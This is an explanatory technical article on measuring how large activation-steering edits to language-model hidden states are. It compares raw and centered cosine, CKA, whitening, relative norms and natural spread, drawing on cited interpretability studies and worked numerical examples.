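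The model is also only slightly more sensitive to single features than to mixtures. With two equally sensitive directions, an equal mixture needs a sine of the angle 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either direction alone to have the same effect. This factor is about 1.06 for p = 2.42, and would be 1.41 if each feature had its own hard threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suspect that the true exponent p is higher because their candidate directions match the model's features imperfectly. In a small artificial network with known features, their method gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, which fell towards 2 as they turned the directions away from the true features.

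They also acknowledge that plateaus may have other causes. Training could make models robust to small perturbations in general, or later layers could move unusual activations back to the region where ordinary ones lie. In either case, one edit can fade before it reaches the output, while another with the same raw cosine but in a more sensitive direction persists.

### Sensitive directions in GPT-2

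Earlier work on GPT-2 small shows how much such findings depend on the directions researchers choose for comparison. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) added vectors of increasing length at layer 6, at every position in about two million tokens of web text. They measured the effect by KL divergence, which compares the next-token probabilities before and after an edit. In their tests with autoencoder errors, described below, the KL divergence was typically almost flat at first, then rose more or less steadily as the vectors got longer.

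Random directions had less effect than differences between pairs of artificial activations drawn from a distribution with the same average and pattern of variation as real activations. Those differences are more likely to point in directions along which real activations vary, so random directions are a weak baseline for judging a steering vector. All the sparse autoencoder features tested had more effect than random directions, but only some had more effect than the differences between artificial activations.

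Lee and Heimersheim also corrected a study by Heimersheim and Mendel from the same year. That study moved activations towards other real activations and towards artificial ones, and found that the output changed sooner when the target was real. Both edits have the form target − h, where h is the original activation, so they partly remove h. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used differences between two other activations, which don't involve h, the effects were smaller and nearly the same for real and artificial activations. Subtracting part of h also changes how far an edit of a given length turns the activation, so the original comparison had matched the edits' lengths but not their angles.

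Long edits could also have little effect. Some sparse autoencoders learn to preserve the model's output instead of copying the activation closely. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations towards these autoencoders' reconstructions, the output changed little until the edit reached a length of about 50, then changed sharply. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average, so an edit more than half that long could leave the output almost unchanged. Training had favoured reconstructions whose errors have little effect on later layers, whereas Sinii and colleagues trained their steering vectors to change the output.

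### Answers that survive a large rotation

Replacing an activation altogether changes it far more than most steering edits do. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested such replacements in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. When the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, Llama solved only 8.7 per cent of the problems and Qwen only 19.8 per cent.

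The researchers then ran each problem again with step-by-step reasoning. They copied the hidden state of one reasoning token into the last position of the direct-answer run, at the same layer, and let the model continue. For more than 99 per cent of the problems, at least one of the many replacements they tried led to the correct answer.

As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues substituted random vectors of the same norm for the hidden states behind the successful replacements. The raw cosine between a random vector and the state it replaces is close to zero, which means a turn of roughly 90 degrees. The model still answered correctly in 20.7 per cent of cases, although the loss of the other correct answers shows that the direction usually mattered.

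The model still solved some problems after the replacement, which is less surprising than it seems from the angle. The replacement changed only one position at one layer, so attention could still retrieve the problem from the other tokens. Some of these may also be problems that the model can solve without any replacement. Steering at every token would leave attention fewer unchanged positions to retrieve the problem from.

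The angle alone therefore doesn't determine whether the output changes. A turn of about 90 degrees left some of these answers correct, while a turn of 5.7 degrees reversed the answer in the three-coordinate network. To predict what an edit will do, we also need to know how the later layers respond to its direction and how close the model was to choosing a different word.

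## Comparing activations after subtracting the mean

The part of an activation that all texts share raises the raw cosine. The centered cosine corrects for this by subtracting that part before measuring the angle. Its value depends on which mean the researcher subtracts, though, and a common way of computing it gives exactly one for almost any steering edit.

### The procedure

A researcher first estimates the mean activation μ from a reference set of unsteered activations at the layer to be steered. For each steered token, the centered cosine is then

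centered cosine = cos(h − μ, h′ − μ)

Both vectors lose the same μ, so the difference between them is still v. Centering leaves the edit alone and changes only what it is compared with. With x standing for h − μ as before, the earlier formula for the raw cosine carries over with x in place of h. If v is perpendicular to x, the centered cosine is

1 / √(1 + (‖v‖ / ‖x‖)²)

In the earlier example, where the mean was 95 per cent as long as the activation, centering lowered the cosine from 0.990 to 0.91.

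Cosines between two steering vectors usually do not require subtracting the mean first. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out that centering does not change a vector built as the difference between two averages, because any constant offset cancels in the subtraction.

Researchers should compute the centered cosine for each token and then average the results. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models each token's state as μ plus independent noise. Averaging n states leaves μ unchanged and shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so averages over long texts have high raw cosines with one another regardless of content. Averaging states also lowers the centered cosine of an edit. In the same example, x had length 31 and v had length 14. Averaging 100 independent states shrinks x to about 3 but leaves v at 14, because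 every token received the same v. The centered cosine falls from 0.91 to 0.22, even though the edit at each token is the same.

### Choosing the reference set

The reference set determines which differences between texts remain in x. If μ comes from general web text and the steered tokens come from chat prompts, whatever chat prompts have in common stays in x and keeps the cosine high. If μ comes from the task's own prompts, x contains only what distinguishes one prompt from another, and the same edit looks larger. Neither choice is wrong, but the first compares the edit with differences among texts in general, and the second compares it with differences among the task's prompts.

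*The False Resonance* (2026) examines a metric that compares the emotion in two speech recordings by the cosine between their embeddings. Raw cosines for random pairs were between 0.92 and 0.98, so the researchers subtracted the mean of whichever dataset they were evaluating. This lets the metric distinguish between pairs within a dataset, but the same two recordings can get different scores depending on which other recordings are in the dataset. Scores centered with the means of different datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

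Estimating the mean from a small reference set adds error. The average of n independent activations typically misses the true mean by about ‖x‖/√n, which for 100 prompts is a tenth of the length of x. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so a thousand tokens from three documents give a much less accurate estimate than a thousand from separate documents.

The reference set should exclude the first token, whose massive activations can dominate the mean. Suppose texts are 128 tokens long, the first token's state has norm 3,000, and the other states have norm 20 and average to zero. If the first token is included, μ has length 3,000/128, or about 23. The other states needed no centering, but subtracting μ adds the same vector to all of them, and that vector is longer than they were. If the edit has length 10 and is perpendicular to both the state and μ, centering raises the cosine at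 an ordinary token from 0.89 to 0.95.

Researchers can also compute a separate mean for each token position, but this fails at the first position if every text begins with the same start token. In a model that reads from left to right, the state at that position depends only on the start token, so it is the same in every text and equals its mean. Subtracting the mean leaves a zero vector, for which cosine similarity is undefined. The type of token matters too. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel found that the most variable coordinates often took distinctive values at full stops as well as at the first position, so a single mean for all tokens may suit neither full stops nor words.

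### Separate means cancel the edit

The most serious mistake is to center the steered activations by their own mean. Take n unsteered activations h₁ to hₙ with mean μ, and add the same steering vector to each. The steered activations are hᵢ + v, and their mean is μ + v. Subtracting it gives

(hᵢ + v) − (μ + v) = hᵢ − μ

If steering adds the same vector v to every activation, subtracting the mean of the steered activations removes v and leaves the centered unsteered activations. The cosine similarity between the two centered sets is therefore one at every token, even if v is a hundred times as long as the activations. Someone whose preprocessing automatically centers each set can mistake a large edit for a small one without noticing.

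Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token, so subtracting the mean cancels the edit. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026), for example, describes its uniform steering as shifting all representations by an equal amount in the same direction. The cancellation is incomplete when the edit varies between tokens, as it does in methods that rotate each state to a target angle, or when steering applies to only some of the tokens. If half of the tokens receive v, the mean shifts by v/2. Subtracting the mean then leaves an edit of v/2 on the steered tokens and creates an apparent edit of −v/2 on the unsteered ones.

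Centering the steered and unsteered activations separately hides less of a constant edit at later layers, because the model gradually turns the edit into one that varies with the input. Sinii and colleagues tracked the shifts caused by a first-layer edit and found that their average cosine with the mean shift was 0.96 one layer later but only 0.31 at layer 25. If the shifts are about equally long, separate centering would leave roughly 28 per cent of a typical shift's length at the earlier layer and 95 per cent at the later one. A plot of the cosines between centered activations by layer could therefore suggest that the edit did almost nothing at first and took effect only late in the model.

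### Similarity scores that center each set

Several scores compare two whole sets of activations, and many of them center each set separately by design. The best known is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proposed for comparing neural networks. Let X hold the unsteered activations, one row per token, and Y the steered ones. Subtract from each matrix its own average row, and call the results X̃ and Ỹ. The linear version, as *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) defines it, is

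CKA(X, Y) = ‖X̃ᵀỸ‖² / (‖X̃ᵀX̃‖ ‖ỸᵀỸ‖)

where the norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With a constant steering vector, Ỹ equals X̃, so CKA is exactly one at the steered layer.

*Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) calls this property invariance to translation, and notes that any similarity score has it if the columns are centered first. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) centers each set by default before computing its scores, which include the RV coefficient, Procrustes similarity and two scores based on canonical correlations. With this centering, a constant edit does not change any of these scores.

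Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can miss a shift by a constant vector v, depending on which distance it uses. RSA lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each set of activations and correlates the two lists. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) observes that the analyst chooses the distance. Adding v to every activation does not change the straight-line distance between any two of them, so RSA with that distance gives a perfect score. Cosine distances do change, because they depend on where the origin is. But Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that RSA with a mean-centering step is largely equivalent to CKA, and that step makes RSA miss the shift again.

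Invariance to translation makes sense when comparing two different networks, whose offsets may have no common meaning, but in steering the translation is the edit itself. It is safer to report CKA alongside a score that does respond to translation. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares a model's layers using the raw cosine and the relative length of each layer's update as well as CKA. If a layer added the same vector to every token, the relative length would reflect the addition even though CKA would not change.

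CKA can also change while a network's behaviour stays much the same, as *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari et al., 2023) shows by altering representations. A low CKA after steering is therefore weak evidence that the output changed.

### Standardising each coordinate

Centering removes offsets but leaves differences in variance, so a rogue dimension with a large variance can still dominate the cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines with human ratings of word similarity. Subtracting the mean alone brought the two closer together in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still drove most of the variation in cosine.

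Standardising, which worked best in their tests, also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation σᵢ over the reference set:

zᵢ = (hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

The steered vector needs the same μᵢ and σᵢ as the unsteered one, because standardising the two sets of activations separately cancels a constant edit, just as subtracting separate means does.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation σᵢ gives typical variation in every coordinate equal weight. This can magnify small changes that may not affect the model's output. For example, if two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, the centered activation (10, 0.1) becomes (1, 1).

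| Edit | Centered cosine | Cosine after standardising |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to the first coordinate | 0.99999 | 0.98 |
| Add 0.2 to the second coordinate | 0.9998 | 0.89 |

After standardising, the second edit looks much larger than the first, although it was 25 times shorter before. Standardising improves the comparison if later layers depend on the second coordinate, but if that coordinate holds only noise, the lower cosine reflects a change in noise.

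Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object to standardising for another reason. They argue that the coordinates of a residual stream are arbitrary, because the layers could work equally well with rotated axes, and that centering alone makes the cosine valid. The claim about coordinates is too strong for models trained with Adam, whose outlying values do line up with the axes, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found. Centering alone was also not enough in the final layer of GPT-2. Still, standardising would give different cosines in two models that differ only by a rotation, as their objection implies.

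### Removing principal components and whitening

Another correction removes whole directions instead of rescaling coordinates. Let u₁ to uₘ be the top m principal components, the perpendicular directions of length one along which unsteered activations vary most. The corrected vector is

x − (u₁ · x)u₁ − … − (uₘ · x)uₘ

Mu and Viswanath (2018) proposed this method under the name "all-but-the-top" and suggested removing about one component for every hundred coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven components from models with 768 coordinates and found that the results depended heavily on how many were removed. Removing one worked better in RoBERTa, but removing any number did not significantly help in the final layer of GPT-2.

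The method assumes that the directions of greatest variation carry little of interest. This assumption is risky for steering, because Aparin and Gaintseva found that turning a state along such directions raised perplexity more than turning it along random ones. If v lies entirely within the removed directions, the correction deletes the edit and the cosine is one. If v lies outside them, both v and any noise become larger relative to what is left.

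*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) shows that removing even one direction can discard information. The paper examines how models represent two time-tracking variables at once, each in its own plane. Removing the direction that the planes most nearly shared made them look much more separate, increasing the angle between the remaining directions from 54.8 to 78.3 degrees. But that direction alone provided about 47 per cent of the above-chance accuracy in decoding one of the variables from its plane.

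Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction, not only along the coordinate axes. It uses the covariance matrix Σ, which records how all the coordinates vary together. Writing x′ for h′ − μ, the whitened cosine is

xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x′ / √((xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)(x′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x′))

Rotating the axes does not change this value, so the objection to standardising does not apply here. Σ is hard to estimate because a model with 4,096 coordinates has more than eight million distinct variances and covariances. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) estimated each layer's covariance from 600 last-token states and added 0.001 to every variance to make the matrix invertible.

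With 4,096 coordinates, 600 states can vary in at most 600 perpendicular directions. The estimated variance in the other 3,496 or more is zero, leaving only the added 0.001. Whitening divides by the square root of the variance, so it stretches these directions about 32 times and shrinks a direction with a variance of 100 to a tenth. An edit in a direction the sample missed would therefore count about 316 times as much as an equally long edit in the direction with a variance of 100. The paper compared two directions within a model, not activations before and after steering, but a steering check with so few samples would have the same weakness.

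Whitening each set of activations separately is meant to make the similarity score unaffected by any invertible linear transformation. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proves that such a score cannot measure meaningful similarity when the activations have more dimensions than there are data points.

Even with enough data, whitening can change a study's conclusions. In the planes experiment, whitening before estimating the planes moved the angle between them into the range expected for unrelated planes. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) applied whitening to seven embedding models before testing them for biased associations between words. The average cosine between embeddings fell sharply in all seven. Some associations lost statistical significance, and others gained it. A lower average cosine does not show whether the results before or after whitening are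 right.

### A bias of 0.36 between cluster centers

A dispute over sparse autoencoders provides the clearest evidence that subtracting the mean matters. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points usually learn different features, so it is hard to know which features are real. In 2025 Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal autoencoders, which build every feature direction as a weighted average of fixed points in the data, and reported that separate training runs learned much more similar features.

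Those fixed points are centers of clusters of activations, and Brzozowski and Chung measured the cosines between them. At layer 6 of Pythia-160m, the average cosine between two cluster centers was 0.362 before centering and 0.002 after. In an image model it fell from 0.298 to −0.001. Researchers judge agreement between runs by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine, so without centering, vectors appear about 0.36 closer together than they should. This raises the measured agreement for any method that keeps its features near the mean, whether or not its runs have learned the same thing. Fel and colleagues state that they standardised their data, which would have removed the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

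The bias inflated the reported agreement, but Brzozowski and Chung's main objection is that the archetypal runs all started with identical features. Their agreement at the end therefore did not show that training had brought them together. Brzozowski and Chung retrained the autoencoders on centered activations and measured the distance between pairs of runs. In Pythia-160m, the distance was 0.200 for ordinary autoencoders with random starts, 0.170 for archetypal ones, and only 0.112 for ordinary autoencoders that started from the same cluster centers. The shared start was therefore enough to produce the agreement. Revealing this required changing the experiment, because centering only corrected the measurement.

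### Why the centered average is near zero

The fall from 0.362 to 0.002 does not mean that the centered vectors point evenly in all directions, for the reason that *IsoScore* gave. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves exactly what the average must be when the centered vectors have equal norms. Subtract from K vectors their own mean, and call the results c₁ to c_K. They sum to zero, so the squared norm of their sum is zero too:

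0 = ‖c₁ + … + c_K‖² = (sum of all ‖cₖ‖²) + (sum of cⱼ · cₖ over all pairs with j ≠ k)

If every cₖ has the same norm r, the first part is Kr² and the second is K(K − 1)r² times the average cosine. Solving for the average gives

average cosine = −1 / (K − 1)

The average cosine does not depend on how the vectors are arranged. If four centered vectors lie on a single line, two pointing each way, then two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of −1. The average is −1/3, which matches the formula.

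One of Brzozowski and Chung's experiments used 4,096 cluster centers, and for that many vectors the formula gives −0.0002. Their centered average may not match this exactly, because they subtracted the mean of the activations rather than the mean of the cluster centers, and because the norms may differ. But almost any arrangement of the vectors would have produced a result near zero. The 0.362 is the informative number because it measures the offset that centering removed.

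Centering forces the average cosine to be near −1/(K − 1), so that average doesn't show that a language model arranges its categories at equal angles, as far apart as possible. Earlier studies, including Abrahao's own, had taken it as evidence of this arrangement. Abrahao recommends looking at how widely the individual cosines are spread.

The identity does not limit the centered cosine between h and h′, but it makes the average between unrelated inputs about zero in any model. That average is therefore a poor baseline for judging the size of an edit. If a researcher finds a centered cosine of 0.91 after steering and an average of 0.00 between unrelated inputs, the comparison does not show that the edit was small. A baseline from chosen pairs, such as prompts that differ in one fact, avoids this problem.

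### When centering made the fit worse

Checking whether a lower cosine is more accurate requires an outside standard. In the study of demographic groups in Mistral-7B, Robbani used the groups' real survey answers. Robbani measured the cosine distance between each pair of groups' activations and the difference between their survey answers, then correlated the two measures across pairs. The table gives the correlations at layer 17 before and after subtracting the mean of all 169 groups.

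| Pairs compared | Raw | Centered |
|---|---|---|
| All groups together | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| Age and party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Education and income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Race and religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

Centering raised the overall correlation but lowered it within each of the three types of group tested. Robbani attributes the overall gain to the types' scales aligning better with each other, not to any improvement within types, and did not adopt centering. Subtracting one mean from all 169 groups also leaves each type's own offset in place, which may explain part of the result. The study tested centering on only three of its six types, and the correlation for race and religion was already weak before centering.

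*From Associations to Activations* (2026) instead reports a gain from centering. Its regression models predicted the cosine similarities between hidden states, and centering raised the variance they explained from 49.3 to 56.9 per cent on average. But centering also changes the similarities being predicted, so the better fit shows that they became more predictable but not necessarily more accurate. Robbani's comparison is the stronger test because the survey answers were the same with and without centering.

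### What an angle around the mean leaves out

The centered cosine depends only on direction, so it doesn't register a change that only lengthens or shortens x. In the earlier example, the mean μ has length 95 and x is perpendicular to it with length 31. If steering doubles x, the centered cosine is exactly one, while the raw cosine falls to about 0.97 because the whole vector turns away from μ. In this case the raw cosine registers the edit and the centered cosine does not, even though the edit doubles the part of the activation that is specific to the input.

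Such changes in size can be informative. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) predicts whether a model's answer is correct from how its hidden states move between layers and tokens. On the Qwen3 reasoning models, scores based on straight-line distance did much better than scores based on cosine, and some of the cosine scores fell below chance. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, cosine could match or beat distance. These cosines were uncentered, but subtracting the mean would not restore the length information that cosine discards.

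Centering also removes the mean μ, which later layers use. Suppose a neuron with weight row w switches on when its input exceeds 3. If we ignore normalisation, its input is w · μ + w · x. Let w · x be zero, and let the edit add 0.2 to the input. If w · μ is 2.9, the input rises to 3.1 and the neuron switches on. If w · μ is −5, the input rises to −4.8 and the neuron stays off. The vectors x and v can be identical in the two cases, so the centered cosine can be the same whether or not the neuron switches on.

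## Measuring the edit against activation norms and natural variation

Centered cosine discards length, as raw cosine does. Dividing the steering vector's length by a typical activation length preserves information about length and gives a number that readers can compare across models. The most common version is the relative edit length ρ, the norm of v divided by the norm of h. However, researchers divide by different norms, and the choice can change the result severalfold.

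### Why a coefficient means little on its own

The length of a steering edit depends on both the coefficient and the length of the direction it multiplies. A coefficient of 2 gives an edit of length 2 if the direction has length 1, but an edit of length 6 if the direction is a difference of means with length 3. Activation norms also differ between models, as in the earlier figures for Llama and Qwen. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) adds that norms grow with model size, so adding a raw difference of means with a raw coefficient gives an edit whose length relative to the activation is unpredictable.

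Norms usually grow with depth too. In GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41. Over twenty layers this compounds to

1.045²⁰ ≈ 2.4

Suppose an edit at layer 10 is perpendicular to the activation and 20 per cent as long, which gives a raw cosine of 0.981 and an angle of 11.3 degrees. At layer 30, a perpendicular edit of the same length is only 8.3 per cent as long as the activation, so the cosine is 0.997 and the angle is 4.7 degrees.

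The same calculation applies to an edit made at layer 10 that the next twenty layers neither amplify nor cancel. The edit has the same length at layer 30, but the normalisation step there divides the whole stream by a norm 2.4 times larger, so the edit enters that layer at about 40 per cent of its strength at layer 10.

The growth in norm may be useful to the model because writing longer new vectors reduces an old vector's share of the stream without cancelling it. Cancelling it would require a new vector of the right length, which later layers can't easily compute because they read only the normalised stream. This is only a hypothesis, and the growth is not universal. The norm falls with depth in some models from the research group EleutherAI, and the start token follows a different curve from other tokens.

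### What researchers divide by

One way to define relative strength is to scale the edit separately for each token. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ v̂

where v̂ is the steering direction scaled to length one. Here α equals ρ at every token. They chose this form because a fixed length could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

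Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, instead adds the same vector at every token and divides its length by r, the average norm of unsteered activations at that layer:

η = ‖v‖ / r

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) sets the length of its edit to c times an average activation norm. The average includes only activations from responses on the negative side of the contrast, such as safe responses when the direction represents unsafe ones.

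A fourth example is an art installation in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct narrates a storm at sea. For *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) steered the text between calm and storm, setting the steering strength relative to each layer's mean norm.

*Hidden Commitment* (2026) expresses the edit strength δ as a multiple of the activation's root mean square (RMS), which is easy to misread as a multiple of its norm. The edit is δ · RMS(h) · v̂, and RMS(h) is the norm of h divided by √d, so the edit's length relative to the activation is δ/√d. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, an edit with δ = 3 is 4.7 per cent as long as the activation.

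The table lists the strengths these studies tested and the raw cosines predicted by the formula if v is perpendicular to h. When a study divides by an average norm, the prediction is for a token with that norm. Measured cosines can differ from these predictions, as the next section shows for a Qwen model.

| Study | Edit length is a multiple of | Strengths tested | Predicted raw cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
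| Xenos and colleagues | The token's own norm | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1 | 1 to 0.71 |
| Hiramatsu and colleagues | The average norm of the negative class | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0.86 to 0.64 |
| Wei and colleagues | The layer's mean norm | Eight values from 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.999 to 0.89 |
| *Hidden Commitment* | The token's RMS | 2 to 12 | 0.9995 to 0.98, with 4,096 coordinates |

Raj tested coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, which correspond to different values of η in different layers and models.

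Researchers differ widely on what counts as a strong edit. Hiramatsu and colleagues call a coefficient of 0.6 or 0.8 weak, depending on the layer, and both are larger than any Wei and colleagues tried. In the installation, steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, where the text also became less coherent. Text generated with the selected settings averaged 3.5 on a five-point coherence scale, while passages from the original novella averaged 4.91. The studies used different models, layers and directions, so a strength of 0.5 may have a different effect in each.

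The choice between a token's own norm and an average also affects which tokens change most. Suppose two tokens have activation norms of 50 and 150, and the layer's average is 100. At a strength of 0.2, scaling by the average adds a vector of length 20 to both, which is 40 per cent of the first token's norm and 13 per cent of the second's. Scaling by each token's own norm adds vectors of length 10 and 30, which are both 20 per cent of the token's norm. But if steering includes the first token in the sequence and its norm is 3,000, scaling by its own norm adds a vector of length 600.

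### The behaviour–capability frontier

Raj asked how far steering can change a behaviour before the model loses too much accuracy elsewhere. The study covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj built the steering vectors from contrasting answers, using the averaging method described earlier. For each model and behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering changed the behaviour most, then looked for the coefficient that changed it as much as possible without exceeding a set limit on lost accuracy.

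The budget was a maximum accuracy loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). A coefficient qualified only if the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy stayed within the budget on all three. Raj then fixed the layer and coefficient and tested them on new questions. The table shows the counts of results for 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction (towards or away from the behaviour).

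| Budget | Combinations with a usable edit | Behaviour still changed | Accuracy still within budget | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 |

At the tightest budget, the behavioural effects nearly always carried over to new questions, but the limit on lost accuracy usually did not. Raj notes that the strict confidence bounds may explain some of these failures. If steering flips 6 per cent of 1,500 answers, half of them from wrong to right, accuracy does not change, but the lower confidence bound on the change is still more than one percentage point below zero.

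Raj does not name a value of η at which capability starts to fall, and concludes that the usable range depends on the model, behaviour, direction, layer and budget. But among the edits chosen under the 3-point budget, larger values of η went with larger increases in prediction error on Wikipedia text. The rank correlation was 0.819 overall and between 0.56 and 0.91 within each model. These edits raised perplexity on that text by 6.63 per cent on average.

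The same edits reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, by an average of 10.24 points. This was far more than the budget allowed on the three benchmarks used to choose the edits. The rank correlation between η and this loss was weaker, at 0.572. Each condition used only 64 problems, and 14 of the 56 conditions showed a clear loss on their own.

Relative length was a poor guide to the intended effect. The chosen edits raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while random vectors of the same length at the same layers raised it by 0.1 points. Raj reports only the target behaviour for the random vectors, so the comparison does not show whether they raised perplexity as much as the chosen edits did.

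In another experiment, Raj held η at 0.20 and measured how steering one behaviour affected the other six. For a perpendicular edit, this η gives a raw cosine of about 0.98. The average change in the probability of an answer was 3.6 percentage points at about 42 per cent of the models' depth, and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the six other depths tested. An edit of the same relative length therefore had two to six times as much effect at about 42 per cent depth as at the other depths.

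### When the norm makes an edit look short

Relative edit length has the same fault as raw cosine, because a shared mean or a few large coordinates can make up most of the norm of h. In the earlier example with a large mean, v was 14 per cent as long as h but 45 per cent as long as x.

Averaging norms over tokens can also make an edit look too small, because a few tokens with very large norms raise the mean. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, the first with norm 3,000 and the other 99 with norm 20. The mean norm is about 50, but the median is 20. An edit of length 10 is about 20 per cent of the mean but 50 per cent of the median, and the second figure is correct for 99 of the 100 tokens.

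The mean also depends on the length of the text. With 1,000 tokens it falls to about 23, and the same edit becomes 43 per cent of it. In the base version of Llama 2 7B Chat, massive activations give the first token a norm of about 3,000. If Raj's calibration data included first tokens, η for the chat model could therefore be well below the true ratio at most tokens.

Researchers can avoid this by leaving out the first token or by dividing the edit's norm by the activation's norm at each token before averaging. In the 100-token example, the average of the individual ratios is 49.5 per cent, close to the median-based figure. The median is convenient when massive activations also occur at punctuation or common words, because researchers don't have to find those tokens first. But the median does not remove μ, which lengthens nearly every activation, so we need a different denominator to account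 for μ.

### Distance from the mean and between activations

One option is the typical distance of an activation from the mean:

s = √(average of ‖h − μ‖²)

Dividing ‖v‖ by s compares the size of the edit with the part of the activation that varies between inputs. This ratio depends on the reference set just as the centered cosine does, but it also detects edits that only lengthen or shorten x.

Another option is the distance between two ordinary activations, which does not require an estimate of μ because the mean cancels when we subtract one activation from the other. For two independent activations,

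average of ‖h₁ − h₂‖² = average of ‖x₁‖² + average of ‖x₂‖² − 2 × average of x₁ · x₂ = 2s²

The last average is zero because x₁ and x₂ are independent and each averages to zero. The typical distance between two activations is therefore √2 times s, so dividing the size of the edit by this distance gives a ratio about 30 per cent smaller than dividing by s. The advantage of using this distance is that researchers can choose the pairs, such as prompts that differ in one fact.

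Both tokens in a pair should be of the same kind. If one is a first token with massive activations and the other is an ordinary word, the distance between their activations mostly reflects the massive values. A rogue dimension that varies a lot from token to token is harder to avoid, because it increases both the length of s and the distance between activations even when the tokens are of the same kind.

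### Natural spread along the steering direction

Measures based on overall distance ignore the direction of v. An activation may vary a great deal in some directions and very little in the one that steering changes. The natural spread σ_v is the standard deviation of h · v̂ over unsteered tokens, and the standardised shift is

z = ‖v‖ / σ_v

A shift of z = 1 moves the activation by one standard deviation along the steering direction. The mean cancels here too, because a standard deviation measures variation around the mean. A rogue dimension affects σ_v only if v has a component along it.

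The natural spread σ_v is a single number, so it is also much easier to estimate than the full covariance matrix needed for whitening. If the values of h · v̂ follow a bell curve, 200 independent tokens are enough to estimate σ_v to within about 5 per cent.

The reference set matters even more here, though, because steering vectors often come from contrasting two classes of activations. Let D be the distance between the two class means and w the standard deviation within each class along the line between them. If the reference set contains equal numbers from both classes, then

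σ_v² = w² + D²/4

With a coefficient of one, the steering vector has length D, so z = D / √(w² + D²/4). This is less than 2 however far apart the classes are, so a researcher who measures the spread on the data used to build the vector will always find a shift of less than two standard deviations at that coefficient. For example, if D = 10 and w = 1, the shift is 1.96 standard deviations of the mixed set, but ten standard deviations within either class.

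The ratio D/w is known as the discriminability index, or d′. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that a higher d′ was associated with better steering on all three of its measures. The paper suggests that moving an activation along the steering direction is more likely to carry it from one class to the other when the two classes are well separated along that direction.

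Separation seems less informative when it isn't divided by the spread. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared the size of the activation difference with steering performance across 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship. This contrast favours measuring separation in standard deviations, but it isn't a controlled comparison because the two studies used different behaviours and scores. A high d′ can also occur alongside other properties that help steering, such as training differences that point in the same direction.

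### One invented edit, four answers

An invented example shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Suppose activations at a layer have a typical norm of 100, a typical distance of 33.3 from their mean, and a standard deviation of 1.67 along the steering direction. The steering vector has length 10 and is perpendicular to both h and x.

| What we divide by | Its size | Size of the edit |
|---|---|---|
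| Typical norm of h | 100 | 10% |
| Typical distance between two activations | 47.1 | 21% |
| Typical norm of h − μ | 33.3 | 30% |
| Natural spread along v | 1.67 | 6 standard deviations |

If a single rogue dimension has a standard deviation of 30, the other coordinates together are typically only 14.5 from their mean. The length of an edit confined to those other coordinates is then 69 per cent of that distance. A researcher who looked only at the raw cosine of 0.995 and the centered cosine of 0.958 would probably still call the edit small.

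If values along the steering direction follow a bell curve, an unsteered activation lies six or more standard deviations above the mean about once in a billion tokens. But many features in language models are inactive on most text, and for these the standard deviation is a misleading measure of how unusual a value is. Suppose a feature has strength 10 on 1 per cent of tokens and strength 0 on the rest. Its standard deviation is about 1, so an edit that raises it from 0 to 10 shifts it by ten standard deviations, even though it has strength 10 on one unsteered token in a hundred.

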